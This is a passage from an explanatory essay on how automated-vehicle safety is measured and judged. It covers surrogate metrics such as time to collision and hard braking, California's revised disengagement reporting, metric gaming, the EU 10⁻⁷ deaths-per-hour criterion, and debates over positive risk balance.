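TTC also works badly at junctions. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, explain that the simplest version treats each road user as a moving point, and two points seldom reach exactly the same place at the same moment. So even when the paths cross, the formula usually predicts no collision and the TTC is again infinite. Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, is better suited to junctions. If a cyclist clears the middle of a junction and a car reaches the same spot 0.6 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.6 seconds, which most people would call a near miss. But the value isn't known until the car gets there, so a vehicle can't use it to decide when to brake.

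Another variant, time to brake, is the time left before braking must begin. A shuttle heading at 10 metres per second towards a fallen branch 30 metres away has a TTC of 3 seconds. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop and must start braking within 2 seconds. On a wet road that halves this deceleration, it needs 20 metres and must start within 1 second, although its TTC is still 3 seconds.

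Hard braking is the easiest surrogate to collect, because any car can log its own deceleration. But like TTC and post-encroachment time, it doesn't show who created the danger and who responded to it. If a car cuts in ahead of the shuttle and the shuttle brakes hard, the event goes on the shuttle's record. RAND therefore favours counting violations of a safety envelope, a boundary around the vehicle that the RSS rules could define, and recording who caused each violation and how quickly the vehicle restored the gap. This measure has the same weakness as RSS, because the size of the gap depends on assumptions about how hard other people brake.

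### Testing a metric before trusting it

The most important property of a metric is validity, which Westhofen and colleagues define as how closely the metric represents the actual probability and severity of an accident. When a metric has a threshold, its validity depends partly on its sensitivity, the share of dangerous situations it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless situations it does not flag.

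In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recorded encounters, 100 were dangerous. A TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds might flag 60 of the dangerous encounters and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. Raising the threshold to 2.5 seconds might flag 90 dangerous encounters and 990 harmless ones, making sensitivity and specificity both 90%. Only 90 of the 1,080 encounters flagged at the higher threshold, about 8%, would be dangerous. An engineer searching recordings for test material might accept that and discard the false alarms by hand, but a regulator who compared two companies by their number of flagged encounters would mostly be comparing false alarms.

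The example assumes that the dangerous encounters are already known, but in practice people disagree about which ones are dangerous. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is no consensus on how risky a TTC between 1 and 2.5 seconds is, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

A metric should also be reliable, so that two assessors who watch the same drive get the same value. Counts of "near misses" are often unreliable because they depend on an observer's opinion. A formula gives the same value every time for the same inputs, but a small change in the inputs can change the value greatly. For example, a car on course to clip a bicycle's back wheel by 10 centimetres may have a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds, but if it is on course to miss the wheel by 10 centimetres, the TTC is infinite, though the danger is almost the same.

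A metric should also show a real change in safety soon enough to be useful. Suppose a software update halves the danger from a fleet that drives a million kilometres a month. If serious crashes fall from one every ten months to one every twenty, the developers will need many years to notice. They could detect the improvement within days if hard braking fell from 2,000 events a month to 1,000, provided that hard braking is a valid metric.

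People deciding whether to deploy a vehicle need figures beforehand, when it has driven few kilometres on public roads. Simulation can supply almost any metric early, but a simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulator. A metric should also be hard to manipulate.

RAND rated several example metrics on four such properties. "Feasible" here means that somebody could collect the evidence at reasonable cost.

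| Metric | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile | High | High | Medium | High |
| Crashes above a set level of damage, per hour | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Safety envelope violations per driver or customer | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Safety-related traffic violations per city block | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Disengagements per closed-course scenario | Low | Medium | High | Low |

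The ratings are expert judgements. The high validity rating for safety envelope violations is partly a hope, because the car industry had no agreed definition of the envelope at the time. The table is still useful because it shows that even its best metric, deaths per mile, doesn't score "high" on every criterion, and deaths are far too rare to guide a new fleet.

### Checking surrogates against crashes

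One way to test a surrogate is to see whether it is more common where crashes are more common. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of hard-braking events per mile with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Most of the researchers were at Google, and the braking data came from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software. The metric's main advantage is that about 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had reported crashes.

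The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the crash rate that controlled for the type of road, the number of lanes, the presence of a ramp and other features. In both states, segments with more hard braking had statistically significantly more crashes. One of the worst places was a short stretch near San Francisco Bay where traffic from two busy freeways has to cross. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California freeways.

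However, the strength of the link differed greatly between the states. The coefficient on hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a segment with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. With 100,000 segments, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the difference, and warn that the braking data came from recent months while the crash data went back years. Whatever the reason, the Virginia coefficient can't be used to predict crashes in California.

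A bigger obstacle to using this result for certification is that the study compares places, while an approval authority needs to compare vehicles. A badly designed merge causes both hard braking and crashes, so the two tend to occur in the same places. But a car that brakes hard less often isn't necessarily safer, because it may be ignoring hazards. Li and colleagues mention two conditions that earlier researchers set for a surrogate measure, which are that it should have similar causes to crashes and correlate strongly with their frequency. The study's data mainly address the second condition, and they come from cars with human drivers.

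*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) compares hard braking with four and a half years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The correlation was strong, particularly for braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line, where a driver has less reason to expect a queue. But eight junctions is a small sample, and rear-end crashes are the type that hard braking is most likely to predict. Hard braking may be of little use for predicting collisions with pedestrians.

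Some researchers try to calculate the crash rate from near misses. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often very rare events occur from the pattern of less extreme ones, much as engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from decades of ordinary floods. *Simulating the Unseen* argues that the result depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution that are hard to check. It concludes that surrogates are reliable for ranking situations by relative severity but not for calculating absolute risk, which seems right on the present evidence. A developer can reasonably use TTC to choose which recordings to examine first, but shouldn't use a count of low values to estimate deaths per billion kilometres.

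### California's disengagement reports

For years the best-known public metric for self-driving cars was the number of disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or a person takes over. California required companies testing on its roads to report them. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Journalists and companies could divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements and rank the companies by the result.

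The definition was hard to apply because a test driver who takes over can't know what the car would have done next. RAND notes that Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and used the results in its reports, so a company that didn't do this could have reported a different total for the same drives. In explaining the change in 2026, the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text of the rule was narrower.

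The companies also drove in different places. If one company drove 10,000 miles in a crowded city centre and another drove 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and each had ten disengagements, the second would appear ten times better, though the difference might come entirely from the roads. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, point out that a company could deliberately lower its rate by choosing its routes, times of day and weather. The rate also couldn't be compared with human driving, because human drivers have no autonomous system to disengage.

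Worse, the metric gave companies a reason to discourage test drivers from intervening. Test drivers are there to prevent crashes, but a cautious driver who takes over early makes the company look bad. RAND warned in 2018 that drivers might try to disengage as rarely as possible. It also saw that the obvious fix, counting only the takeovers that simulation shows were necessary, could create the opposite problem, because drivers could then take over freely. The total would also depend on the quality of the simulator.

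RAND argued that disengagements mean little while a company is still developing its system but matter once the company is trying to demonstrate that the finished system is ready. If a test driver prevents a crash during the demonstration, the crash count will be zero, and only the disengagement will show that there was a problem. The metric failed in California largely because a development log was used as a public measure of safety.

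On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that removed the requirement to report disengagements. The California DMV said it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful metric, and accepted the industry's argument that many occur for routine reasons. Companies testing with a driver must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system driving reliably. Companies testing without a driver must report immobilisations, in which the vehicle stops and can't continue by itself. They also report miles driven each month. Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting under them.

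The new count should contain fewer trivial events, but it still relies on the company's judgement. If a system in working order pulls out in front of a motorcycle and the test driver stops it, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Jenihhin and colleagues described similar disputes over how to classify faults in chips, and here the dispute concerns the type of error that matters most in an automated car.

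California also introduced reports of hard braking. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. The company must state what the car was braking for, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing, so anyone with the data can calculate the TTC by dividing the distance by the closing speed. This is an improvement on merely counting events, but the 35 mph threshold excludes many residential streets and school zones. The California DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and it wanted to avoid filling the reports with harmless stops. That reasoning fits the risk of being hit from behind, but makes much less sense for the risk of hitting a child in front of the car.

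### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gyagenda and Roth apply it to the disengagement rate. A falling rate may have been a fair sign of progress while engineers used it privately. Once investors and the public judged companies by the rate, companies could easily improve it by avoiding difficult streets.

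The same could happen to hard braking. A car can brake at 4.9 metres per second squared any number of times without triggering a report in California. A developer could therefore reduce the count to zero by making the car anticipate hazards earlier, which would improve safety, or by capping its braking just below the threshold, which would be dangerous.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because an optimiser will find gaps in a metric more thoroughly than a dishonest manager would. Westhofen and colleagues describe how developers build metrics into the software that plans a car's path, which then searches for the path with the best value. If the planner's only safety goal is to keep the TTC above 2 seconds, following a lorry at 5 metres and equal speed is an ideal solution.

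One defence against cheating is to combine metrics that are hard to cheat on at the same time. Limiting how hard the car can brake reduces the count of hard braking, but the car then gets too close to things more often. Driving very slowly improves both metrics, so a third, such as journey time, is needed to detect it. Another defence is to keep the full recordings, as Middleton recommended for military robots, so that an auditor can calculate a metric the company wasn't trying to improve.

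### What to divide by

A count of events can't be interpreted without a measure of how much driving produced it. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), a study of harsh driving in Milan, cites earlier research in which a road segment's length and amount of traffic were the strongest predictors of a high number of harsh-braking events. A map of raw counts would therefore mostly show which roads are long and busy.

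Crash counts are usually divided by distance, but the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a city taxi service and a motorway coach service each drive a million kilometres. The taxis average 20 km/h on 5 km trips and have ten crashes, while the coaches average 100 km/h on 50 km trips and have four. The coaches have fewer crashes per kilometre, but twice as many per hour and four times as many per trip.

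| | City taxi | Motorway coach |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes per 10,000 hours | 2 | 4 |
| Crashes per 100,000 trips | 5 | 20 |

The taxi is two and a half times worse by distance, twice as good by time and four times as good by trip. All three comparisons are valid. Distance suits comparing two ways of making the same journey, while time is more relevant to someone who works in the vehicle all day. But a company that is allowed to choose its denominator after seeing the results will probably choose a flattering one.

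Some kilometres are also harder to drive than others. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) criticised companies for reporting how far their test vehicles had driven without disclosing the weather, the traffic or the time of day. It is better to compare vehicles within the same ODD, or to divide by the number of times the relevant situation occurred. For the shuttle, "safe-gap violations per 1,000 cut-ins" would be far more informative than "per 1,000 kilometres", because kilometres driven on an empty road include no cut-ins.

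### Weighing severity and counting other harms

TTC doesn't measure how severe a collision would be. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds, and so does a car 2 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second. Yet the first collision could kill someone, while the second might only scratch the paint. Some variants correct for this, such as the Crash Index Function, which combines TTC with the severity of the potential collision.

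A regulator can choose to count only crashes above a set severity, such as those causing injuries rated 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from minor to unsurvivable. This gives a cleaner number but discards most of the data. The alternative is to add up the harm from all crashes, in money or in years of healthy life lost, but the total then depends on how each kind of harm is weighted. Suppose one version of a shuttle's software causes 40 scrapes that cost $2,000 each, and another causes 10 such scrapes and one serious injury. If the developers value the injury at $500,000, the second version is much worse, with a total of $520,000 against $80,000. If they value it at $50,000, the second version is slightly better, with a total of $70,000. Engineers can't settle that choice by measuring more carefully, so they should publish the weights and the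 separate counts along with the total.

Some harms involve no collision. If a driverless car freezes across the exit of a fire station, it can delay an ambulance without a crash, a near miss or hard braking, so every metric discussed so far could still be perfect. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These duties suggest metrics such as the share of calls answered in time and the number of minutes a stopped car blocked the road. The reports of immobilisations supply part of the data.

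A vehicle can also cause crashes that it isn't in. If a robotaxi stops abruptly in a traffic lane, the two cars behind it may collide with each other. RAND proposed the idea of "roadmanship" for this, meaning driving without creating hazards and responding well to the hazards that others create. RAND concedes that roadmanship is difficult to define, and nobody can calculate it without a definition.

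### The metric sets from SAE, AVSC and RAND

Several organisations have tried to define common metrics so that each company doesn't have to invent its own. In August 2025 SAE published J3237, *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems*. It defines a set of metrics for how well a system drives, describes their uses and alternatives, and cites research linking a metric to safety outcomes where such research exists. By design, it doesn't recommend thresholds or explain how to combine the metrics. Until regulators or the industry agree on values, users must choose their own. Two companies could therefore both follow J3237 while one counts a violation when time-to-collision (TTC) falls below 1 second and the other when it falls below 3 seconds, which would make their totals hard to compare.

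The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry group whose members in 2023 included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Volkswagen (AutoVision News, 2023). Its set of metrics is for companies that run fleets of driverless vehicles, and is meant to support the decision to deploy them and the monitoring that follows. It recommends both safety outcomes and metrics that predict them, and it applies to any vehicle, whatever sensors or software it uses. A later document, AVSC (2023), suggests comparing the system's behaviour with that of human drivers, including how predictable it is and how closely it resembles theirs. Predictability has a clear benefit, because other people can avoid a car more easily if they know what it will do. Similarity is a more doubtful goal, because many people have unsafe driving habits, such as tailgating.

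| | SAE J3237 | AVSC | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main user | Developers and outside evaluators | Companies running driverless fleets | Policymakers, the public and developers |
| Contents | Definitions of driving metrics | Safety outcomes and predictive metrics | Leading and lagging measures, by stage and test setting |
| Main contribution | Common formulas | A basis for deciding to deploy | Criteria for judging any metric |

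RAND's framework is the oldest of the three and the least precise about formulas, but the most helpful for interpreting the numbers. It distinguishes three stages (development, demonstration and deployment) and, within them, three settings (simulation, closed tracks and public roads), and shows that the same metric can mean different things in each. A simulated crash during development may be a success, because the engineers have found a fault without hurting anyone, while the same crash in a final demonstration is a reason to delay the launch.

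All three deal mainly with the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Scores for a single component, such as how often the camera software recognises a pedestrian, are useful to engineers but don't show whether the car would have stopped.

### Several metrics or one score

Wishart, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Safety Performance Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, planned to combine their metrics into an overall score for a vehicle's driving safety. There is a good case for a single score, because approval is a yes-or-no decision, passengers won't read a long list of results, and a company with many separate results can advertise only the best ones.

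When several measures are combined into one score, strength in one area can conceal weakness in another. Suppose a car's score is the average of its marks out of 100 for keeping a safe gap, obeying traffic rules and crossing junctions. A car with marks of 100, 100 and 40 scores 80, and so does a car with 80 for each. The first is probably dangerous at junctions. Changing the weights would help in this case but create a similar problem elsewhere.

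Most of the literature favours using several metrics. Westhofen and colleagues recommend a combination because each metric suits only some situations. TTC, for example, fails at junctions. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a study for the planned British regulator, also concludes that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics isn't enough and that regulators need both leading and lagging indicators. An authority can still reach a yes-or-no decision by setting a minimum for each metric and requiring the vehicle to meet them all, so the car that scored 40 for junctions would fail whatever its other scores.

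Setting a separate minimum for each metric makes it more likely that a good enough vehicle will fail by chance. If such a vehicle has a 5% probability of failing each of 20 metrics, it has a 64% probability of failing at least one, assuming the results are independent. The authority can reduce this probability by using fewer metrics or collecting more data. It shouldn't let the company drop a failed metric or change its threshold or denominator afterwards. The authority and the company therefore need to agree on the metrics, and on how to calculate them, before the first test.

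## Setting the pass mark

Once the authority and the company have agreed on the metrics, they need to decide what value each one must reach. ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a vehicle's electronics, doesn't supply these values. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and leaves society's moral views to determine which risks are unreasonable. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk" when it acts against defects. A pass mark has to turn "unreasonable" into something an assessor can check, and regulators and engineers have five main ways to do this.

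| Approach | The system passes if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Its risk is below a fixed number | One number rarely suits every road and service |
| Comparable transport | It is no more dangerous than the service it resembles | Somebody has to choose the service |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Its maker has taken every safety measure that is worth the cost | Somebody has to put a price on a life |
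| Positive risk balance | It causes less harm in total than human drivers | The total can fall while some people's risk rises |
| Competent and careful driver | It does at least as well as such a driver would | Crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest |

Unlike the others, the third approach sets no level of risk at which the maker can stop making improvements. Suppose a fleet of shuttles already meets its limit, and a second lidar would cost €2,000 per vehicle and prevent one death for every 1,000 vehicles over their working lives. That is €2 million per death prevented. A fixed limit gives the maker no reason to fit the lidar, but "as low as reasonably practicable" requires it unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. However, a dangerous vehicle could pass if every improvement to it were expensive, so the approach only makes sense when combined with an upper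 limit on risk.

### The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines several of these approaches. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route or as self-parking cars. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This definition combines the comparable transport and positive risk balance approaches. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology, where such information is available.

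A footnote suggests an absolute figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing these vehicles to market. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the risk is still not unreasonable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the definition and the figure unchanged.

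For a fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each run 12 hours a day, the figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows one death about every 2.3 years. Dividing it by the average speed gives a rate per kilometre, which is 2 deaths per billion kilometres at 50 km/h and 4 at 25 km/h. A slow vehicle may therefore kill twice as many people per kilometre as a fast one and still pass. The footnote also doesn't specify whether an hour spent waiting for passengers counts as operation. If it does, the measured rate for a robotaxi that waits half the time is half its rate per hour of driving.

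The Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, so it is a rough estimate of how dangerous human driving was there in 2022. The US figure from the 2023 NIST workshop, one death per 73 million miles, is about 8.5 per billion kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, more than four times the EU figure. The EU figure looks rounded to a power of ten, and the ratio depends on the speed chosen for the conversion, so the comparison doesn't show that American drivers are four times as dangerous. Still, a company that promised only to match the US average could fall well short of the European criterion.

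In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published voluntary guidance titled *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. In it, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues stress that 10⁻⁷ is only one example of how to use accident data. This figure describes the whole transport system, so it doesn't reflect the particular roads or type of vehicle. It also doesn't account for how careful drivers perform, although under the regulation manufacturers should consider this where data exist. They suggest that a manufacturer could make up for these gaps by setting a stricter threshold.

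The guidance also gives examples of comparable services: a bus for a shuttle, a taxi for a robotaxi, and a lorry for a vehicle that carries goods between depots. These comparisons can still mislead if the vehicles carry different numbers of passengers. If a bus carries 20 passengers on average and a shuttle carries 5, four shuttles have to run for every bus they replace. If each shuttle caused as many deaths per hour as a bus, it would match the bus on that measure, but the shuttle service would kill four times as many people. A rate per passenger-kilometre would show this difference, but the guidance's example rates are per hour, per kilometre or per trip of the vehicle.

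The manufacturer chooses the service, the metric and the threshold, and has to justify them. In an addendum to the guidance, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) describe the authority's task as judging whether the manufacturer's evidence is correct and complete. The authority can refuse approval if the justification is weak. But two authorities could accept different thresholds for similar shuttles, and under EU rules an approval from either gives access to the whole EU market. A common threshold for each type of service would prevent this, once there were enough data to set one.

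### Stated requirements and residual risk

Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish two things that a manufacturer must show. One is that the system meets the stated requirements. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, it must not hit a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The other is that the residual risk, the risk that remains after the system has met those requirements, is acceptable. Residual risk includes situations that no requirement covers, such as a pedestrian who sprints across, and unusual conditions in which the system fails to meet a requirement.

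The guidance describes estimating the residual risk of each such situation, combining the estimates and comparing the result with the threshold. For the ring-road shuttle, an illustrative calculation might look like this:

| Situation | How often it occurs | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trailer stopped ahead, sun in the camera | Once in 20,000 hours | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
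| Lorry ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pedestrian runs across the carriageway | Once in 5,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is below 10⁻⁷, but if stopped trailers are three times as common as the developers assumed, the first line rises to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the total to 11.5 × 10⁻⁸, which fails. An error of that size is quite possible, because the developers may have seen only two or three such trailers. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because these situations are rare and unusual. They recommend supporting the numbers with qualitative arguments. The sum also counts the risk of every unlisted situation as zero.

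The calculation is still worth doing because it shows the authority which situations contribute most to the risk. The developers could remove over a third of the estimated risk by improving how the shuttle detects low trailers. They could also keep it off the road when the sun is low.

### Which human driver

Most of these approaches compare the system with a human driver, and the result can depend on which human drivers are chosen. Suppose that human drivers cause 8 deaths per billion kilometres, and that drunk or otherwise impaired drivers cover 2% of the distance but cause a quarter of the deaths. The other drivers then cause 6 deaths in 980 million kilometres, or about 6.1 per billion. A system that causes 7 deaths per billion kilometres is therefore safer than the average driver but not the average unimpaired driver.

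A system that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober one would reduce deaths if it replaced a representative sample of all driving, including drunk driving. The average is therefore the right benchmark for estimating the effect on the whole country. But sober drivers who switched to the system would be worse off, as would the passengers of sober taxi drivers it replaced, so the sober driver is the better minimum for approval. The law doesn't let someone who drives well on forty-nine trips drive drunk on the fiftieth, and there is no good reason to make that allowance for a machine.

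An expert driver would be a stricter comparison still. It has some appeal, since the system never gets tired and a developer can copy good driving to every vehicle. But "expert" is hard to define, and a rally driver's skill at controlling a skid has little to do with giving way to cyclists. Requiring expert performance could also keep off the road a system that would be safer than nearly all the drivers it replaced.

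A fair comparison with human drivers must cover the same kinds of roads and conditions. Suppose the national rate is 8 deaths per billion kilometres, but the rate on dual carriageways in dry daylight is 3. A shuttle with a rate of 4 in those conditions could be advertised as twice as safe as human drivers, although it would be more dangerous than the people driving beside it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore advises against simply using a national fatality rate. Many recent cars also brake automatically in an emergency, so a new automated car should be compared with a person driving a new car. Ciuffo and colleagues note that aggregate accident data don't clearly show the effect of such technology.

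Countries and databases also define crashes differently and miss different proportions of them. If many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, while a company reports all of its own, the automated fleet will look worse than it is. Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that the people involved in fatal crashes, whether responsible or not, don't represent the average careful driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, report that public data on automated vehicles, such as the crash reports NHTSA collects, lack the distance driven. Waymo can calculate its own crash rate, but it has an obvious interest in the result.

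### The competent and careful driver

The new UN regulation uses a standard of conduct. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January 2026 draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This wording rules out drunk and reckless drivers as benchmarks. Assessors can also use the standard, unlike a crash rate, to judge a single manoeuvre by asking whether a careful driver would have slowed down there.

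People disagree about what a careful driver would do, and the UN bodies have not settled on one way to find out. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept that applies to any technology. The manufacturer explains how it has determined and applied the concept, including any national differences. It may use a reference driver, which engineers can express as equations, or assess the system's behaviour, or combine methods. The proposal does not presume that any of these is better. The version that the United Kingdom submitted to UNECE in May 2026 takes much the same approach.

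This flexibility suits a rule that has to work for both a parking system and a motorway lorry. But two companies can claim to match the driver it describes while making quite different assumptions about that driver. One might assume a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the other 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the second driver travels 15 metres further before braking, so a system can pass the second company's test and fail the first's. Authorities should ask for these assumptions before they look at any results.

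### Who bears the risk

A lower total can also conceal a change in who gets hurt. Suppose that replacing human drivers on some city streets changed the number of deaths per billion kilometres as follows:

| | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

The vehicles have a clear positive risk balance, because deaths fall by more than a third. But 50% more pedestrians and cyclists die than before, and they gain none of the convenience. Some people would accept this, since three lives are saved overall and most pedestrians also travel by car. The objection is that the developer could probably fix the problem, for instance by making the vehicles slow down near crossings, but has no reason to if the test counts only total deaths.

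Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must show that the system doesn't increase risk, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. If "pedestrian crossing the road" is one of the scenarios, a vehicle like the one in the table should fail. The regulation also forbids a system to treat the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of its occupants, or to weigh lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable.

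The result of the scenario test depends on how narrowly the scenarios are defined. If "collisions at junctions" is a single scenario, a drop in crashes between cars can hide a rise in crashes with pedestrians. If there are thousands of narrow scenarios, almost any system will be worse than a human in at least one, because software makes some mistakes that people hardly ever make. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus because it was tracking the front half and ignoring the rear. With a separate scenario for articulated buses, that robotaxi would probably have failed the test however well it drove otherwise. A sensible compromise is for the authority to fix a moderate number of scenarios in advance, with separate ones for pedestrians, cyclists and children.

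Risk can also move between neighbourhoods, which neither a total nor a list of scenarios would show. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, and Koopman and Widen count 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They find this concerning, but note that the district is one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls. The robotaxis may just have met more fire engines there. To tell whether the robotaxis behaved worse in the Tenderloin, one would need the number of incidents per emergency call in each district.

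### Koopman's objections to a net-risk test

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known critic of using net risk alone. In a talk, Koopman (2024) called being better than a human driver overall "only a starting point". In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), he and the lawyer William Widen object that a good average can excuse negligent driving and leave dangerous features in place. They also object that a fair human baseline is difficult to find and that risk may be transferred to vulnerable people.

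*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. A fleet could do this once and still injure fewer people per kilometre than human drivers. But a person who drove off without checking where the injured pedestrian was would be held responsible, even with a previously clean record.

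US regulators already work partly this way. Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA looks for particular defects and patterns of crashes and hasn't historically considered a vehicle's net risk. One recall concerned a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and nobody had to show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall.

Net risk also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi as safe as a human-driven car would increase deaths if most of its passengers came from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. According to *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a software update can undo a positive risk balance that a company has already demonstrated.

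These are good reasons for not relying on net risk alone, but regulators still need to consider it. If they judged vehicles only by their worst individual mistakes, one bizarre crash could lead them to ban a fleet that would prevent hundreds of deaths. They would do better to require a positive risk balance and also require the company to fix specific dangerous behaviour, whatever the average risk. Koopman takes a similar position, treating a positive balance as necessary but not sufficient.

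### Whether to approve a modestly safer system

A stricter pass mark can also delay the safety benefit. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on the trips an automated fleet could take over, and the fleet would cause 10% fewer. Approving it now would save 10 lives a year. If the authority instead waits five years for a system that would cause 90% fewer deaths, 50 people die whom earlier approval would have saved. Operating the fleet might also help its developers reach 90% sooner.

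This argument is sound if the system really is 10% safer. But deaths are so rare that a new fleet's record can't show whether its system is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, and the more dangerous system would cause 50 additional deaths over the same five years. A small expected advantage is therefore a weak reason for rapid deployment, and a large one is much better because it leaves room for error. Koopman makes a related criticism of companies that justify real risks today by the safety they hope to achieve later.

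Public opinion also favours a margin. Ciuffo and colleagues say that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and that manufacturers may take this into account. They don't say how much safer the vehicles would have to be. People have some grounds for this attitude, since a pedestrian doesn't choose to take part in a company's rollout, and a fault in shared software can affect every vehicle at once. It is still partly inconsistent, because a death matters equally whoever was driving. The guidance suggests tightening the criteria over time, and Koopman recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them as a launch date approaches.

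An authority can also limit the number of vehicles, so that a mistaken approval does less damage. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each run 10 hours a day and meet the 10⁻⁷ criterion, they will cause about one death every two years. If they are ten times as dangerous, they will cause five or six deaths a year. That is serious, but a fleet of 100,000 would cause many more deaths before anyone noticed the problem.

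In March 2026 the Commission lifted this cap for self-parking cars, but set them a stricter pass mark in return. They may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path. This would be impossible on a motorway, but it is feasible in a car park if the car is slow enough, because braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 5.8 metres from 30 km/h and only 16 centimetres from 5 km/h. The manufacturer has to choose a maximum speed that suits the car park, including its blind corners and narrow lanes.

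## Testing against traffic scenarios, with the cut-in test worked through

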